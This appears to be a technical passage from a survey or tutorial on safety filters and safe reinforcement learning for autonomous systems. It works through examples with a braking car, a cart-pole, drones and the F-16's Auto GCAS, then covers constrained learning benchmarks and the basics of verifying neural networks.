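Each row shows what the filter would require if the car were still travelling at 20 m/s at that distance. If the learned controller never brakes, the filter with γ = 1 starts slowing the car at 48.6 m, and the braking builds over about three seconds to a peak of roughly 6 m/s².

A barrier function h is valid only if every safe state has an available action that meets the condition. The car's h is valid because the demand never exceeds a while h is zero or positive. Schoellig and colleagues note that for complicated nonlinear systems, a valid h is generally hard to construct and covers only part of the largest safe set. Using a valid h is easier than constructing one. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, the filter only has to solve a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers handle quickly. A reachability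 value function can also serve as h, and for the braking car the two have the same formula.

### Filters that plan a way out

Predictive safety filters need only a small safe set in advance, called the terminal set, where a simple controller can keep the agent safe indefinitely. For the car, this could be every stationary state short of the obstacle. At each step, the filter searches for plans that lead from the current state to the terminal set and meet every constraint on the way. It picks the plan whose first action is closest to the learned action, applies that first action and then plans again.

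If the model is exact and a plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step, because the agent can follow the rest of the old plan and then switch to the simple controller. Engineers allow for disturbances by tightening the constraints. The filter ignores disturbances when planning but keeps the plan some distance inside the limits, and a second controller keeps the real state within a "tube" around the planned state.

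The planning horizon has to be long enough for a plan to reach the terminal set. With a horizon of two seconds, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² can lose only 14 m/s. At 20 m/s, no plan ends with the car at rest, so the filter can't certify any action, even if the obstacle is a kilometre away. A longer horizon fixes this but takes more computation, which the car has to do while driving. Engineers can also enlarge the terminal set. Brunke and colleagues describe a version that starts with a conservative set and adds the states the agent has passed through safely on earlier runs.

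Model predictive shielding is a variant that needs less computation because it simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. If that policy is to brake fully in the lane, the filter will reject a swerve that is safe only if the car keeps moving past the obstacle.

### Shields for finite models

If a model has a finite number of states and actions, a program can work out in advance which actions to forbid. Suppose a car has speeds of 0, 10 and 20 m/s and distances in multiples of 10 m. It can hold its speed or brake at 5 m/s², and each choice lasts two seconds. The program marks every collision as unsafe and deletes each action that could lead to an unsafe state. It then marks any state with no actions left as unsafe too, and repeats until nothing changes.

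The result, called a shield, is a table of permitted actions. At 20 m/s, the car may hold its speed if it is at least 80 m away, must brake if it is 40 to 70 m away, and has no safe action if it is closer than 40 m.

The shield is exact for the finite model. It protects the real car only if the model includes every transition the car can make, so the model has to round a distance of 47 m down to 40 m and include the transitions that occur on a slippery road. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does on a reachability grid.

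### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture replaces the whole controller instead of adjusting its action. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes it as two controllers running in parallel. One aims for high performance and may use neural networks, while the other is conservative and carefully engineered. Engineers work out the conservative controller's recovery region, the states from which it can always keep the system safe, and the system switches to that controller at the edge of the region. Similarly, the Boeing 777 has a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the 747's design limits.

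The trusted controller should be simple because verification takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code whose verification took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

A simple controller also limits the recovery region, which contains only the states that controller can handle. If the car's trusted controller never brakes harder than 4 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s has to switch to it with 50 m left to stop, even on a dry road.

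| Filter | Needed beforehand | Work at each step | What the agent does instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A model, a disturbance bound and a valid h | One small optimisation | The closest action that meets the barrier condition |
| Predictive filter | A model, a disturbance bound and a small terminal set with its controller | A plan over the whole horizon | The first action of the closest safe plan |
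| Shield | A finite model with every possible transition | Looking up a table | An action that the table permits |
| Simplex | A verified controller and its recovery region | Checking whether the state is near the region's edge | Whatever the trusted controller chooses |

### A hand-written filter for traffic

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can work as a filter on top of any driving software. Its safe set comes from an interpretation of the legal duty of care instead of a computation. For a car following another in the same lane, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives the minimum safe distance as

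d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a_acc during the response time and then brakes at b_min or more. The front car brakes at b_max or less.

When the gap falls below d_min, the filter holds the rear car to these limits until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is too small. If there are several other cars, the filter calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest. This works because the framework's definitions never require a car to speed up for one neighbour and slow down for another.

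Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car has a response time of half a second, may accelerate at 0.3 g during it and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the safe distance is 18.3 m. But if the front car has better tyres and brakes at 10 m/s², the safe distance is 23.3 m. A rear car following at 18.3 m would then hit the front car at about 8 m/s in the worst case that the rule permits.

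The rear car can't check b_max, which is an assumption about how hard the front car can brake. The paper acknowledges that its proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. An infinite b_max would remove the assumption, but the rear car would then have to keep the same 43 m as from a stationary obstacle, which would disrupt normal traffic. The paper therefore proposes that regulators set the parameters, perhaps with different values for wet or icy roads. Regulators can decide which assumptions a car may make, but they can't make other drivers comply with them. The framework aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, so a crash after unexpectedly hard braking could injure the car's passengers without violating the guarantee.

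### A filtered learner

Brunke and colleagues tested a predictive filter on the cart-pole, a standard problem in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. They trained a controller in simulation with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and used a version of the controller that was not very good at the task.

The controller violated the constraints on its own but stayed within them when the filter was added. The filter changed actions most often early in the run, when the system was about to cross a limit or leave the set of states that the filter could still correct. Brunke and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They compare trajectories and give no failure rate over many runs, so the experiment shows that the combination can work but not how reliably. It also covers one simple simulated machine whose equations are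 well known, which is close to the best case for a filter that relies on a model.

### When filters cost too much or fail

A filter built for bad conditions will override many actions that would have been safe. If an engineer lowers a from 7 to 4 m/s² to cover snow, the barrier filter starts braking at 70 m instead of 48.6 m, even on dry roads. One remedy is to narrow the disturbance set as data comes in. Brunke and colleagues describe a reachability filter that does this with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts an unknown function from data and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. But data collected during a dry autumn could narrow the set too much to cover icy roads.

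The filter and the policy can also work against each other. A policy rewarded for speed and trained without the filter may accelerate towards every obstacle and brake only when the filter intervenes. Brunke and colleagues warn that training the policy separately from the filter can lead to poor performance. Engineers can instead train the policy with the filter switched on and subtract a penalty from the reward at each override. They can also build the search for the nearest safe action into the policy network, using a solver that lets training account for the correction. A policy trained either way may come to depend on the filter and could be dangerous without it.

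Sometimes no action meets the filter's condition. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) attributes this to unmodelled dynamics or sensor noise, and says it happens often in practical systems with hard constraints. Suppose the car is 28.7 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, but its sensor reads 28.0 m. Then h is −0.57, and the barrier condition requires 7.2 m/s² of braking. If the brakes can deliver only 7 m/s², the optimisation has no solution, although the car could still stop in time. Software without a rule for this case might return an error and let the learned action through.

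One such rule is to carry on with the last backup plan that passed the check. Another is to use soft constraints, as at Safety Level I, with a penalty on the amounts ε by which the filter exceeds its limits:

λ₁‖ε‖₁ + λ₂‖ε‖₂²

The first term adds up the violations, and the second penalizes large ones more heavily. Schoellig and colleagues explain that for convex problems, a large enough λ₁ gives the same answer as the hard constraints whenever those have a solution. In the example, the car would brake at 7 m/s², its maximum. But the filter no longer guarantees safety while ε is above zero.

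A predictive control barrier function builds on the same idea by measuring how much the best available plan must violate the constraints from the current state. Actions that reduce this violation lead the agent back towards the safe set. The 2024 paper uses an explicit approximation of this function in the filter.

The most dangerous failure is an unsafe action that passes the check. Suppose the filter assumes a = 7 m/s², but the road permits only 4 m/s². The car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it is already too close when the filter first acts at 48.6 m. At 40 m the filter certifies 3 m/s² as enough. The road permits that much braking, so the car slows exactly as the filter's model predicts, and its motion doesn't reveal the error. If the learned controller never brakes, the braking that the filter requires exceeds 4 m/s² only at about 30 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 8.6 m/s, compared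 with about 13 m/s under the original rule of full braking from 28.6 m.

Learning the model from data doesn't remove this danger, because any error in the learned rate of change of h can lead the filter to certify an unsafe action. The remedy is to include the error in the condition. If the car may slow by up to E less than the filter asks, the condition becomes

b ≥ a(1 − γh/v) + E

With E = 1 m/s², the filter requires 4 m/s² at 40 m instead of 3, and up to 8 m/s² at the boundary. Other methods require the condition to hold for every model that fits the data, or for the true model with a stated probability, which gives a Level II guarantee. All of these methods depend on the error bound being right. According to Brunke and colleagues, checking such assumptions before a robot operates is an open problem.

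### What the filter has to perceive

The calculations so far assume that the filter has the correct distance, apart from one small sensor error. Jackson and colleagues argue that for cars this assumption leaves out the hardest part, because interpreting sensor data is more complicated and error-prone than control. In a standard Simplex design, only the controller has a trusted counterpart. Both controllers depend on the same perception software, so the safety argument has to cover that software too.

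They want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor for a car can't be all three, and give snow as an example. A LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, picks up reflections from snowflakes. A simple monitor could ignore anything that accounts for less than 10% of the points, but it might then miss a motorcycle. If it reacted to fewer points, it would brake for snow on an empty road. Software that can tell snow from obstacles would solve this, but it would probably be too complex to verify. They make the same complaint about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which relies on the car's full perception system.

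In certified control, proposed by Jackson and colleagues, the main software must submit a certificate to a monitor with each action it proposes. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the action, such as LiDAR points showing a clear path ahead. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main software can choose which readings to include but can't fabricate them. The monitor only checks the signatures and whether the points cover the path densely enough, which is much easier than picking those points out from readings caused by falling snow. Jackson and colleagues tried this on a race car and formally verified the LiDAR check. The design still relies on the sensors, brakes and steering working correctly, and a certificate showing a clear path doesn't show whether the road has enough grip.

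### A filter that flies fighter jets

The US Air Force regularly uses a filter that largely avoids the perception problem. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, for example after losing consciousness in a hard turn. It overrides a human pilot rather than an autonomous agent, but the principle is the same.

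According to a news report from Edwards AFB, an Air Force flight-test base, the system acts when the aircraft's predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the jet upright and pulls up at a nominal 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground. For a jet diving at 30° and 250 m/s, the pull-up alone takes about 210 m of height, which is equivalent to the car's stopping distance. The Air Force Test Center's *F-35 Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology* reports that the system first prompts the pilot, takes over only if the pilot does not respond, and then hands back control.

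Air Combat Command reports that tests of the automatic ground collision avoidance system, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real ones, the failure rate is below about 0.18% with 95% confidence. The Air Force began installing the system across its F-16 fleet in 2013. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory helped develop the system, so this count isn't independent, but it is based on specific events rather than a statistical estimate.

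The Navy is adopting similar protection. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, reports successful tests of a related system on its older Hornets. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports plans to install Auto GCAS on the newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

Auto GCAS has an easier problem than a car does because the ground doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* says that the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in a camera image. It waits until the last instant to act, so it doesn't interfere with normal low flying. Its guarantee depends on the position and the map being correct, and on the jet still being able to pull up.

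The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Such accidents account for 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Most aircraft losses therefore have causes that the filter does not protect against. One such cause is mid-air collision, for which the team has developed a separate system.

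## Reinforcement learning with safety constraints

Safe reinforcement learning makes safety part of what the learner optimises, so that the learned policy needs less correction from an external safety filter. Most of its methods need no model or disturbance bound but reach only Level I. Others learn the dynamics while keeping the agent in a region already known to be safe, and can reach Level II or III if engineers give them correct information about how smoothly the dynamics vary.

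### A budget for unsafe events

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning: in each state s the agent picks an action a, which determines its reward r and the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version adds the expected-cost limit of Safety Level I, with a cost c (1 for a crash, say) and a budget d. The learner then has to

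maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards and costs count for less. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, describe this as the most widely adopted formulation in safe reinforcement learning.

Lagrangian methods turn the budget into a price. Let J be the quantity that the task should minimise, such as travel time, and J_c the expected total cost. The learner works with

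L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ(J_c(π) − d)

It adjusts the policy π to lower L, and then adjusts the price λ:

λ becomes max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

where η is a step size. The price of a crash rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the car is 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and one road in 100 is snowy, which limits braking to 4 m/s². The car can't tell which roads are snowy. If it brakes gently from 50 m, it never crashes. If it waits until 28.6 m and brakes hard, it saves 1.07 seconds but crashes on every snowy road. Late braking therefore causes 0.01 crashes per stop, which exceeds the budget of 0.001 by 0.009, while early braking leaves the whole budget unused.

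Late braking gives a lower L when λ × 0.01 is less than 1.07, that is, when λ is below about 107. With η = 1,000, λ starts at zero and climbs by 9 per update, so after 12 updates the learner switches to early braking. λ then falls by 1 per update until late braking gives the lower L again. From then on, the learner repeats a cycle of ten updates, braking late in one and early in nine.

The crash rate averaged over the cycle is exactly 0.001. But one policy in ten crashes ten times as often as the limit allows, and an engineer who stops training at the wrong moment will deploy it. The policy that solves the constrained problem brakes late on a random tenth of its stops, because keeping the crash rate below the limit would make it slower.

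Practical versions try to damp these swings. One adjusts λ with a proportional-integral-derivative controller, the kind of feedback rule that thermostats and cruise controls use. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) still find that Lagrangian methods often produce unsafe policies when the penalty is small and overcautious ones when it is large, and that results depend heavily on the settings.

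Some methods do not use a Lagrange multiplier. CRPO improves the reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces the cost otherwise. Another method adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so that the policy can behave more carefully when little of the budget is left.

### Small updates and safety critics

Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to stay within budget at every update instead of only at the end. The learner has data from its current policy and must predict how much a new one would cost. That prediction is reliable only if the two policies behave alike, so each update stays inside a trust region, a set of policies close to the current one:

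maximise the reward subject to J_c(π) ≤ d and D(π_now, π) ≤ δ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ. If no policy in the region meets the budget, a recovery step reduces the cost as much as possible within the region, regardless of reward. Brunke and colleagues say the method achieves "near constraint satisfaction" at each iteration, which they classify as Level I.

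The recovery step can leave the learner with a poor policy. In an example by Wagner and colleagues, the cost budget is zero and the agent earns its reward by entering a second state, where one action is safe and another sometimes incurs a cost. Entering that state less often cuts the cost fastest, so the learner does this instead of learning the safe action. If its first policy enters the state half the time, no later policy will enter it more often, and the agent never gets more than half the reward it could have earned safely.

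Their own method requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, which leaves room to increase reward. They prove that it approaches the lowest possible cost, and the best reward achievable at that cost, if there are finitely many states and the learner computes each update exactly. The practical version estimates gradients from samples, and for this version they prove only that a small enough step along the true gradients gives an improvement.

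A safety critic is a network that estimates, before the agent takes an action, the probability that the action will lead to a future failure. If the estimate is too high, the agent picks another action or hands over to a learned recovery policy. This resembles a safety filter, but Brunke and colleagues rate it at Level I because the critic is learned without a model and can be wrong. One version, the conservative safety critic, is trained to overestimate the danger. Critics learn from states labeled safe or unsafe, so they need examples of failure, and a car that has never slid on ice has no examples of that failure to learn from.

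### What an expected-cost limit permits

Suppose the limit is an average of 0.01 crashes per episode, and one episode in 1,000 contains an icy road. A policy that crashes on every icy road but nowhere else averages 0.001 crashes per episode, a tenth of the limit. If braking earlier on ice would reduce its reward elsewhere at all, the optimal policy under the constraint is to keep crashing. The policy could crash every time in ten equally rare scenarios and still meet the limit.

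The formal definition is stricter because Tomilin and colleagues state the constraint for every starting state. If the starting state recorded the ice, a policy that was certain to crash there would break the limit. In their experiments, they follow the common practice of averaging the cost over episodes, using 128 episodes for each final policy. A sample of that size has an 88% chance of missing a scenario that occurs once in 1,000 episodes.

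Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so a policy that crashes at step 500 of every episode meets a discounted limit of 0.01. Tomilin and colleagues avoid this when scoring policies by adding up the costs without a discount.

Their budget of 25 per episode is also common in other benchmarks. In tasks where each step in violation costs 1, an agent can break the rule on 24 steps of every episode and still count as safe. Wagner and colleagues consider positive budgets suitable for wear or battery use but not for catastrophes, since no fatal collision is acceptable. They therefore set the budget to zero. Because costs can't be negative, an expected total of zero means that the probability of any violation is also zero, so the limit on the average becomes very close to a hard constraint.

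However, the learner can only estimate that expected total. After a thousand episodes without a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

### Training for bad cases

The learner can limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst share α of episodes, instead of the average over all episodes. Suppose one policy bumps the obstacle at 1 m/s in one episode out of 100, and another hits it at 10 m/s in one episode out of 1,000. The expected impact speed is 0.01 m/s for both. With α = 0.1%, the CVaR is 1 m/s for the first policy and 10 m/s for the second, so a CVaR limit between those values would allow the first policy and rule out the second.

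If the cost only records whether the car crashed, CVaR adds less than it seems to, because it equals the crash probability divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting the average over the worst 1% to 0.01 is the same as limiting the crash rate to 0.0001. This limit would rule out the policy that always crashes on ice, but so would a smaller ordinary budget. Tail averages also take many episodes to estimate, because only ten of every 10,000 episodes fall in the worst 0.1%.

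Robust reinforcement learning replaces the average over dynamics with the worst case. It looks for

the policy π that minimises the maximum of J(π, f) over all dynamics f in a set D

This is a game like the one in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but scored on the total cost of a run instead of its closest approach to failure. An exact solution is usually infeasible to compute. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning approximates it by training a second policy to apply the disturbances, updating the two policies in turn. The resulting policy's robustness depends on the trained opponent, which may never find the worst disturbance. Brunke and colleagues describe a variant that uses a population of opponents, which makes the policy harder for new opponents to exploit.

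In domain randomisation, engineers train the policy without an opponent, in a simulator that randomly varies friction coefficients, masses or visual scenes. Brunke and colleagues cite a drone that learned to fly from camera images using only such a simulator and then avoided collisions better in the real world.

But training on random draws again optimises average performance. If the simulator draws the grip evenly between 1 and 8 m/s², a car that always starts braking 100 m away at 20 m/s will crash on average in one draw out of seven. Whether training removes those crashes depends on how heavily the engineer penalises them. Robust training over the same range would require the car to start braking 200 m away, so that it could stop even at the lowest grip. Schoellig and colleagues add that engineers can't easily tell in advance how much performance they will lose by randomising.

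### Learning the dynamics from inside a safe region

The methods described so far require no knowledge of the dynamics, and none of them can rule out a failure in advance. To rule one out, the learner must infer something about states it hasn't visited, which requires an assumption about how those states relate to the ones it has visited.

In a Gaussian process, the link is the kernel κ, a function that states how closely the values at two points are related. Let y hold the measurements, K the kernel values between the measured points, k those between the measured points and a new point z, and σ² the variance of the noise. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction at z has

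mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = κ(z, z) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

The measurements y don't appear in the second line. With a fixed kernel, the uncertainty depends on where the agent has measured but not on what it found, so surprising readings don't increase the model's uncertainty.

Suppose the car's prior estimate of grip has a mean of 6 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1, and the car measures exactly 7 at one point. With a common kernel, the correlation between two points falls with distance as exp(−distance²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale that the engineer picks or fits to data. The car needs a lower bound on the grip 50 m further on, set two standard deviations below the predicted mean.

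| Length scale ℓ | Predicted grip | Lower bound | Stopping distance from 20 m/s at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 6.6 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² | 40 m |
| 500 m | 7.0 m/s² | 6.8 m/s² | 29 m |

If the road there permits braking at 5.5 m/s², the car with the shorter length scale stops with over 3 m to spare, while the other car, using the same measurement and formula, hits the obstacle at nearly 9 m/s.

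Schoellig and colleagues show the same effect with a simulated car that learns the height profile of bumpy ground but has no data for one stretch. A model with the right structure predicts the missing stretch well, but unsuitable kernel settings or building-block functions can make the prediction biased and overconfident.

They then use the learned ground model in a predictive controller with a speed limit of 0.6. At each planned step the controller must satisfy

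|v| + βσ_v ≤ 0.6

where σ_v is the predicted standard deviation of the speed. If σ_v is 0.05, for example, β = 2 caps the planned speed at 0.5. With β = 0 the car broke the limit. With β = 2 the violations subsided, but the car performed its task less well. Data from the missing stretch then recovered some of the lost performance without violations.

A controller that plans several steps ahead must also calculate how uncertainty grows from step to step. No exact formula exists for nonlinear dynamics, and Brunke and colleagues warn that the usual approximations can cause the controller to violate constraints more often than the stated probability allows.

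#### Trying new settings without a crash

SafeOpt, a method from 2015, uses Gaussian processes to tune a system by experiment. It starts from a setting that engineers know to be safe and tries a new one only if the model's lower confidence bound for its safety is above the required threshold. It picks the setting with the most uncertain outcome from those that might enlarge the safe set or perform best. The original version needs both a kernel and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the safety measure can change as the setting changes.

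A simplified, noise-free version could tune how late a car brakes from 20 m/s on a dry test track. The car first brakes 40 m from an obstacle and stops 11.4 m short of it. Each metre of later braking actually reduces this margin by one metre. If the engineer sets the assumed bound on this rate to L = 2, the method allows only half the remaining margin to be used at each step. It next tests braking at 34.3 m, then 31.4 m, and approaches the true limit of 28.6 m without crossing it. If the engineer instead sets L = 0.5, the method allows braking at 17.1 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s.

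In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole policies. Their method enlarges a region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller brings the system back to a chosen resting state. For a robot balancing a pole, this is the range of positions and speeds from which the pole returns upright. The engineer supplies an initial safe policy and a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is lowest at the resting state. If this quantity falls at every step from every state inside one of its level sets, the system can't leave that set.

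A Gaussian process learns the unknown part of the dynamics. The method certifies states where the Lyapunov function falls even under the most pessimistic prediction, then sends the system to the most uncertain of these states to collect data. It repeats this with the larger region that the new data supports. The method can check only a finite grid of states, so it uses known Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps. For example, if the function falls by 0.02 at a grid point and that fall can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the check covers every state within 0.02. The guarantee is at Level II if the constants are right, but if they are too small, the certified region can include states from which the pole falls over.

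#### Shrinking the disturbance set

Robust adaptive predictive control assumes a known equation with a fixed but unknown parameter. It achieves Level III but requires bounds on both the parameter and the noise.

Suppose a car's grip is constant and lies between 4 and 8 m/s², and each measurement is off by at most 0.5 m/s². At first, the car has to allow 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. A reading of 6.2 narrows the grip to between 5.7 and 6.7, and a second reading of 6.6 narrows it to between 6.1 and 6.7. The car now needs to allow only 32.8 m. It can permanently rule out the excluded values because the grip doesn't change.

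Now suppose the third reading is 5.0, which implies a grip between 4.5 and 5.5. No value fits all three readings, so at least one assumption must be false. The errors may be larger than 0.5, or the grip may have changed. This contradiction warns the engineer, but a false assumption doesn't always produce one. If the third reading had been 5.8, the range would have narrowed to between 6.1 and 6.3, and the engineer would not have noticed that a true grip of 5.6 was outside it.

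A framework that Fisac and colleagues published in 2019 lets the disturbance vary from state to state. A Gaussian process estimates the range of disturbances at each state from the gap between predicted and measured motion, and reachability analysis uses these ranges to compute the safe set for a filter. While the system runs, the framework compares new measurements with the estimated ranges. If the measurements no longer fit, the filter uses a smaller part of the safe set and intervenes earlier.

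The online check can detect overconfidence caused by a wrong kernel, but it works only if the error shows up in the car's motion before the car reaches a state from which it can't recover. With the barrier filter designed for a grip of 7 m/s² on a road with 4 m/s², the error doesn't show until the car is about 30 m from the obstacle. By then the car is travelling at 17.7 m/s and needs 39 m to stop, so it can't stop before the obstacle.

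A short, hard test of the brakes on an empty stretch would have given the warning in time. Schoellig and colleagues describe controllers that plan such tests, an approach called dual control. It adds a term to the objective to reward actions expected to reduce uncertainty about the dynamics. The engineer has to decide how much performance to give up for that information.

### What prior knowledge buys

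Four shortened rows from the table of requirements and guarantees in Schoellig and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial show how much the guarantee depends on what engineers know beforehand.

| Method | Prior knowledge | Treatment of errors | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Linear dynamics, at least locally, or known building-block functions | Bounds on the coefficients | Constraints met robustly or with a stated probability |
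| Gaussian process | Prior mean, kernel and noise model | Probabilistic bounds on predictions | Constraints met with a stated probability, or in the worst case within a confidence region |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | Reward, states and actions; sometimes the structure of the model | Uncertainty of the learned model, for example from several networks | Through added tools such as barrier functions or filters, or soft constraints |
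| Model-free reinforcement learning | Reward, states and actions | Not modelled explicitly | "None intrinsic" |

Although the last row lists no intrinsic guarantee, one can still come from outside the learner. The tutorial trains a model-free learner to swing up and balance a pole on a cart that must stay within a stretch of track. With a barrier filter active throughout training, the learner stayed within the track limits and reached high scores after fewer interactions. The filter needed a model of the cart, so this learner relied on prior knowledge.

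### Two comparisons on simulated machines

Brunke and colleagues tested the value of learned dynamics on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to reach a hovering position without crossing a boundary. They gave the controller a prior model whose mass and moment of inertia were 150% of the true values. This model underestimated the drone's response to full thrust, so with an ordinary predictive controller the drone quickly crossed the boundary.

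A second controller corrected the model with a Gaussian process fitted to 800 samples, or 80 seconds of flight. It kept a distance from the boundary proportional to the Gaussian process's 95% confidence interval and reached the target without a violation. The comparison shows single trajectories, so it illustrates the mechanism but gives no failure rate. The error in the prior model was also constant, which makes it easier to learn than, say, a gust of wind.

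The second comparison used the cart-pole task with limits on the cart's position, and any violation ended the episode immediately. One learner was plain PPO. Another received a penalty for coming close to the limit. A third had a safety layer that learned a linear approximation of how each action affects the constraint and replaced unsafe actions with the nearest ones it predicted to be safe.

Over ten training runs with different random seeds, both safety-aware learners matched plain PPO's final performance with far fewer violations. The safety layer had the fewest violations and learned just as fast, but it needed careful tuning of the setting that controls how early it reacts. All the learners still broke the constraint during training because they had to learn from experience what it meant.

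Each of these learners used more than nine hours of simulated time, while the drone's controller needed a couple of minutes of data. The machines and tasks differ, so this comparison is rough, but much of the gap comes from the prior model, which was useful even though it overestimated the mass by 50%.

### Violations in current benchmarks

Newer benchmarks use far more data. CRAX is a set of eight simulated tasks that runs on graphics processors. Tomilin and colleagues used it to train seven safe learning methods and plain PPO for 500 million steps per run. If each step took a tenth of a second on a real robot, one run would last about 19 months. The tasks include steering between hazards, running under a speed limit, and making a spider-like robot walk while keeping some of its legs off the ground.

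No method was best across the tasks, so an engineer has to test several on the system in question. Each method needs more than one training run. Tomilin and colleagues found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs with different seeds and slowly after that, and they settled on ten.

Final scores don't measure what happens during training, which matters if the robot learns in the real world. *CSPO* (2026), which introduces a constrained learning algorithm of the same name, measures violation frequency, the share of training epochs, excluding the first 30%, in which the average cost exceeds the limit. It also measures recovery time, the number of epochs the learner takes to get back under the limit. The braking learner that brakes late in one update out of ten would have a violation frequency of 10% and a recovery time of one epoch. CSPO's costs swing less than those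 of Lagrangian methods and generally return below the limit sooner. Both measures use the average cost of an epoch, so an epoch with a few serious violations can still count as safe.

Learning a model of the dynamics seems to reduce constraint violations but not eliminate them. *CAPSULE* (2026) adjusts the learner's actions using several learned dynamics models. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it had the fewest violations of the methods compared. A Lagrangian method had the most violations but earned more reward than *CAPSULE*, which the paper attributes to the Lagrangian method's disregard for the constraint. The test ran ten episodes after each training update, enough to compare the methods but too few to measure how often any one policy fails when failures are rare.

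*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a lower bound on the probability that the agent stays safe, which, according to the paper, existing safe reinforcement learning algorithms don't provide. The learner builds a barrier function from its own experience, which includes safety violations, though these become much rarer later in training. Stricter safety requirements led to more violations because a smaller safe set is easier to leave. On a simulated four-legged robot, training took twice as long as with the other methods.

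In nearly all of these experiments, the learner received its state as numbers, such as joint angles, speeds and distances to hazards. Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents on camera images of 64 × 64 pixels, taken from the robot or from outside it. They conclude that learning safe policies from pixels "remains largely unsolved".

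## Guarantees for agents that act on camera images

Safety proofs for control start from a state, such as a distance of 28.6 m and a speed of 20 m/s, but a camera supplies neither number. Tomilin and colleagues tried to train safe policies from images of 64 × 64 pixels. Even an image that small consists of 12,288 colour values, and the distance to a pedestrian is only implicit in them. The failure set for the braking car is d < 0. Nobody can write a comparable formula for the set of all images of a pedestrian, because it would have to cover every coat, posture, street and kind of light while excluding statues and posters.

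Brunke and colleagues leave perception out of their survey but list imperfect state measurement among their field's open challenges. A vision network's errors are harder to handle than ordinary sensor noise because they can be large and depend on what is in front of the camera. If a network mistakes a pedestrian in a grey coat for a lamp post in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next thirty, so averaging over frames won't help.

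Some researchers prove properties of the vision network itself. Others bound the network's error and prove that the controller is safe under that bound. More recently, researchers have replaced the hand-written state with a representation learned from images and computed the safe set in that representation.

### Checking a whole set of inputs at once

Neural network verification checks whether a trained network's output has a given property for every input in a given set. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

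Suppose a tiny network decides whether the car brakes. Its input x is a change in the brightness of one patch of a known image, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Its output is

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

and the car brakes if y is positive. The engineer wants to prove that the car brakes for every x between −1 and 1. Testing can't settle this, because there are infinitely many values to try.

A verifier passes the whole set through the network instead. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. y could equal −0.5 only if both terms equaled 1 at once, which is impossible because x and −x are never both positive.

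The verifier can then split the set at zero. The second term is zero if x is zero or more, and the first term is zero if x is negative. In both cases y is at least 0.5, so the network brakes for every x in the set.

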